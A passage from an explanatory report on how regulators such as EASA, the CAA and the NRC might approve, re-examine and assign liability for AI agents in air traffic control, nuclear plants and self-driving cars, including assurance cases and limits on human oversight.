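The 2024 guidance would also have been little use to the project. It covers certain kinds of machine learning, but not reinforcement learning, and neither Hawk nor Falcon learns from data. Even for the kinds it covers best, EASA said it would at first refuse learned components at the two most critical of the four software assurance levels used in air traffic management. An agent that keeps aircraft apart might well belong at one of those levels.

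EASA (2026) took comments on a proposed new edition from June to 12 August. The new edition would add reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (software that reasons with explicit rules) and Level 3.

Binding rules are at an earlier stage. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, with general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned it for 2026.

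EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists the regulations the agency intends to amend, including the one on controllers' licences and those on air traffic equipment. The licence regulation is probably on the list because human controllers will have to learn how to work with AI software, not because EASA plans to license the software itself.

### Approving air traffic equipment

Two EU regulations from 2023 set out the equipment route. EASA's *NPA 2025-06* explains that one covers the certification and declaration of air traffic equipment, and the other covers the approval of organisations that design or produce it. Equipment that helps controllers separate aircraft needs a certificate from EASA. An approved manufacturer can declare that some other kinds of equipment, such as radar, comply.

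An older regulation, from 2017, is closer to approving a team. It treats equipment, procedures and people as one "functional system" and requires an air traffic service to assess the safety of any change to it. Replacing one of a sector's two controllers with an agent would change all three parts, so the assessment would have to cover handovers and staffing as well as the software.

Britain kept the 2017 regulation when it left the EU, but the 2023 regulations came too late to become British law. If NATS wanted to use an agent at Swanwick, it would have to notify the CAA of the change and carry out a safety assessment. The CAA could then review the change before the agent entered service.

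The CAA published its general position in 2024, in *Building Trust in AI* and *CAA's Response to Emerging AI-Enabled Automation*. These papers set out principles, such as transparency and accountability, and plans for regulation, but no standard that an agent could pass. Keane and colleagues expect the CAA's detailed guidance to resemble EASA's, which would make it easier for a developer to seek approval from both.

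### How far the AI Act reaches

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems by people who can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components in critical infrastructure, "e.g. transport", among the high-risk uses. The Act's own list is narrower and includes road traffic and electricity supply but not air traffic.

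The duty therefore applies to European air traffic control only indirectly. Article 108 of the Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA's rulemaking will turn the duty into specific rules, which have no fixed date for taking effect.

A nuclear plant in the EU is different because it supplies electricity, so Article 14 would apply directly to an AI safety component there from 2 December 2027. The EU postponed the start from August 2026 in amendments that the Council approved on 29 June. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the amendments also let the Commission limit the Act where sector-specific law, such as that for medical devices, already has similar requirements.

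Even at a nuclear plant, the Act might not cover the agent. One of its recitals describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". A program that watches for dangerous pressure fits that description better than an agent that runs the plant. Another recital excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so an agent built like Hawk might not count as AI. The duty of oversight could then apply to the monitor but not to the software making the decisions, which would be odd, and nuclear regulators shouldn't rely on the Act to fill the gap.

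### Who may touch a reactor's controls

US rules allow only licensed operators and supervised trainees to manipulate a nuclear plant's controls, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines as apparatus that directly affects the reactor's power or reactivity (how fast the chain reaction is growing or shrinking). But automatic systems already move control rods at many plants, and the NRC reviews these systems as part of the plant's design. It could in principle approve an agent the same way.

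The agent could not replace the crew. A plant with one reactor needs at least two senior operators and two other operators on site for each shift. Even if the agent did half the work, the plant would still need that many operators unless the NRC approved a different arrangement, as it did for NuScale.

Part 53, a framework for advanced reactors that the NRC proposed in October 2024, would make such arrangements more common. Under the proposal, each company could set out its own staffing plan and justify it by analysing what the operators had to do. If a plant would keep the public safe in an accident without any action by operators, its staff could work under a general licence, and the company rather than the NRC would examine each person. Part 53 would also let a reactor follow demand from the grid automatically, as long as an operator or an automatic system could refuse an unsafe request.

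In July 2026 the NRC proposed a much wider revision. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page document that combines decades of modernisation in one rule. The NRC can change staffing numbers and examinations through such rules, but only Congress can change the Atomic Energy Act, which requires the NRC to license individuals as operators.

### The careful and competent driver

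Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines the two routes. The government authorises a self-driving car as a vehicle, but ministers must write safety principles with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

The phrase has to become something engineers can test. The Department for Transport asked for evidence on the principles in 2025, and the government aims to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, shows one way to make the phrase testable. It models how a competent and careful driver responds when another car cuts in. In the model, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.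 The braking then builds over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity.

Suppose the other car is travelling 10 metres per second slower and keeps a steady speed. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the modelled driver starts braking, 5.5 metres while the braking builds up and 3.9 metres at full braking, so the driver needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid a crash. An automated car that started with a 25-metre gap and still hit the other car did worse than the benchmark, but with a 15-metre gap the modelled driver would have crashed too.

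Regulators could write a similar model of how a competent controller handles emergencies, with times for noticing a conflict, choosing a turn and speaking to the pilot. A model for planning would be much harder to write, because a controller can arrange the same traffic in many acceptable ways. For planning, an instructor's judgement is still the best available benchmark.

### What an assurance case adds

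An assurance case is a structured argument for why test results should persuade a regulator, which the results alone don't show. Evidence supports smaller claims, which in turn support a main claim. The CAA already recommends such cases for safety requirements in air traffic systems.

Keane and colleagues are building one for Project Bluebird's digital twin. The main claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses, chiefly training and testing agents. Four lines of argument support it:

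- The data going into the twin are good enough.
- The virtual airspace represents those data properly.
- The twin predicts flights well enough.
- Agents can connect to the twin, and testers can assess them in it.

One small claim under the third argument is that simulated Boeing 737-800s vary as much as real ones when they descend. To support this, the team compared simulated and real airspeeds using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The distance was 0.159 in the upper part of the descent, which means that for some speed, the share of aircraft flying slower than it differs by about 16 percentage points between the simulated and real data.

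The case also records the assumptions behind the evidence. Here, the team assumes no fixed threshold for failure and begins by judging whether the distributions look alike. A regulator can see that this claim needs a pass mark much more easily than they could from a general report on the twin's accuracy.

Each of the four arguments depends on the ones before it. A reviewer who is 95 per cent confident in each, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only about 81 per cent confident in all four (0.95⁴).

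The fourth argument adds the human standard to the equipment case. Agents would have to keep aircraft separated at all times and match experienced controllers on other measures, such as fuel use. The team wants to test them on all 12 versions of the assessment that the college can give its trainees. It also plans an automatic check for ensured separation, the point on which Hawk and Falcon failed.

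An agent in live use would need a further case with safety as its main claim. Keane and colleagues also doubt whether anyone can assure the twin and an agent separately, since the two together might behave in ways that neither does alone.

The main weakness of an assurance case is that the people who write it usually want the regulator to accept it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The Nimrod had a safety case, but the official review found that the case was full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway". An agent's assurance case would need a reviewer with the time and incentive to look for reasons to reject it.

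### Does an update need a new examination?

EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that are "frozen" when the regulator approves them. Keane and colleagues note that both EASA and the FAA regard learning during live operation as incompatible with current certification. Somebody therefore has to assess every improvement to an agent.

Controllers learn every day without retaking their basic examination, because colleagues and periodic assessments would probably reveal a decline. Rules for modifying equipment depend more on what the change could do. A US nuclear plant, for example, can often modify equipment without the NRC's permission, but not if the change more than minimally increases the likelihood of a malfunction in important safety equipment. The principle is good but hard to apply to an agent, because a small change in its code can greatly change its behaviour.

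Testers could measure the change in behaviour by showing the old and new versions of the agent the same recorded situations. Four hundred hours of traffic at two instructions a minute would give 48,000 decisions, and a computer running at 50 times real speed could finish in eight hours. If the versions differed in 2 per cent of cases, instructors could review all 960 or a sample of them. Both versions should start from the recorded traffic for each decision, so that they always face the same situation.

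An update that changed neither the agent's decisions nor the controller's display would not need a new examination. An update that changed how the agent separates aircraft should lead to a new examination of every competency, because an agent can get better at one skill while getting worse at another. The supply of unseen exercises limits how often the agent can be re-examined. If each update required a new version of the assessment, monthly updates would use up all 12 versions in a year. Developers would have to release updates less often, or the college would have to write more exercises.

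### Who answers for an error?

At EASA's Level 2, the person using the system "consistently remains accountable for the operations". This rule is simple and gives controllers a reason to pay attention, but it is fair only if they can see the agent's errors in time to correct them. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility but not the power to prevent harm.

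Under the Automated Vehicles Act, by contrast, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, and the company behind the system answers to the regulator. The person must take over when the car signals, but the signal must leave them enough time to do so.

Air traffic law has no such arrangement yet. In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September, EASA (2026) still listed responsibility under advanced automation as a question for them to ask. In Britain, the Law Commission has been examining liability for autonomous flight.

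A fair rule would hold each party responsible for what it could have prevented. The developer would be responsible for how the agent behaves in the conditions it was approved for. The air traffic service would be responsible for using it outside those conditions, or for giving one controller too much to supervise. The controller would be responsible for ignoring a clear warning, but not for missing an error that the display hid.

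### Decisions too fast to check

Whether a supervisor can be responsible for each decision depends partly on whether there is time to check it. If a controller needs 20 seconds to check an instruction, an agent that gives two a minute takes up 40 seconds of every minute. At four a minute, the controller would need 80 seconds, so some instructions would go out unchecked. EASA's paper suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic, which a trial could test by measuring how long a proper check takes. A regulator could then limit the agent's rate of instructions or the number of aircraft it handles.

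If the agent has to work faster than anyone can check, someone other than the controller must oversee its individual decisions afterwards. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which developers and others study many decisions together and correct the system. The controller could still be responsible for switching the agent on in suitable conditions, responding to its alarms and taking over when prompted.

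Nuclear plants have long divided responsibility this way. An automatic trip can begin inserting the control rods before an operator has read the first alarm. Nobody expects the operator to approve the trip beforehand, and the company that runs the plant answers to the NRC for setting the right limits and testing the equipment.
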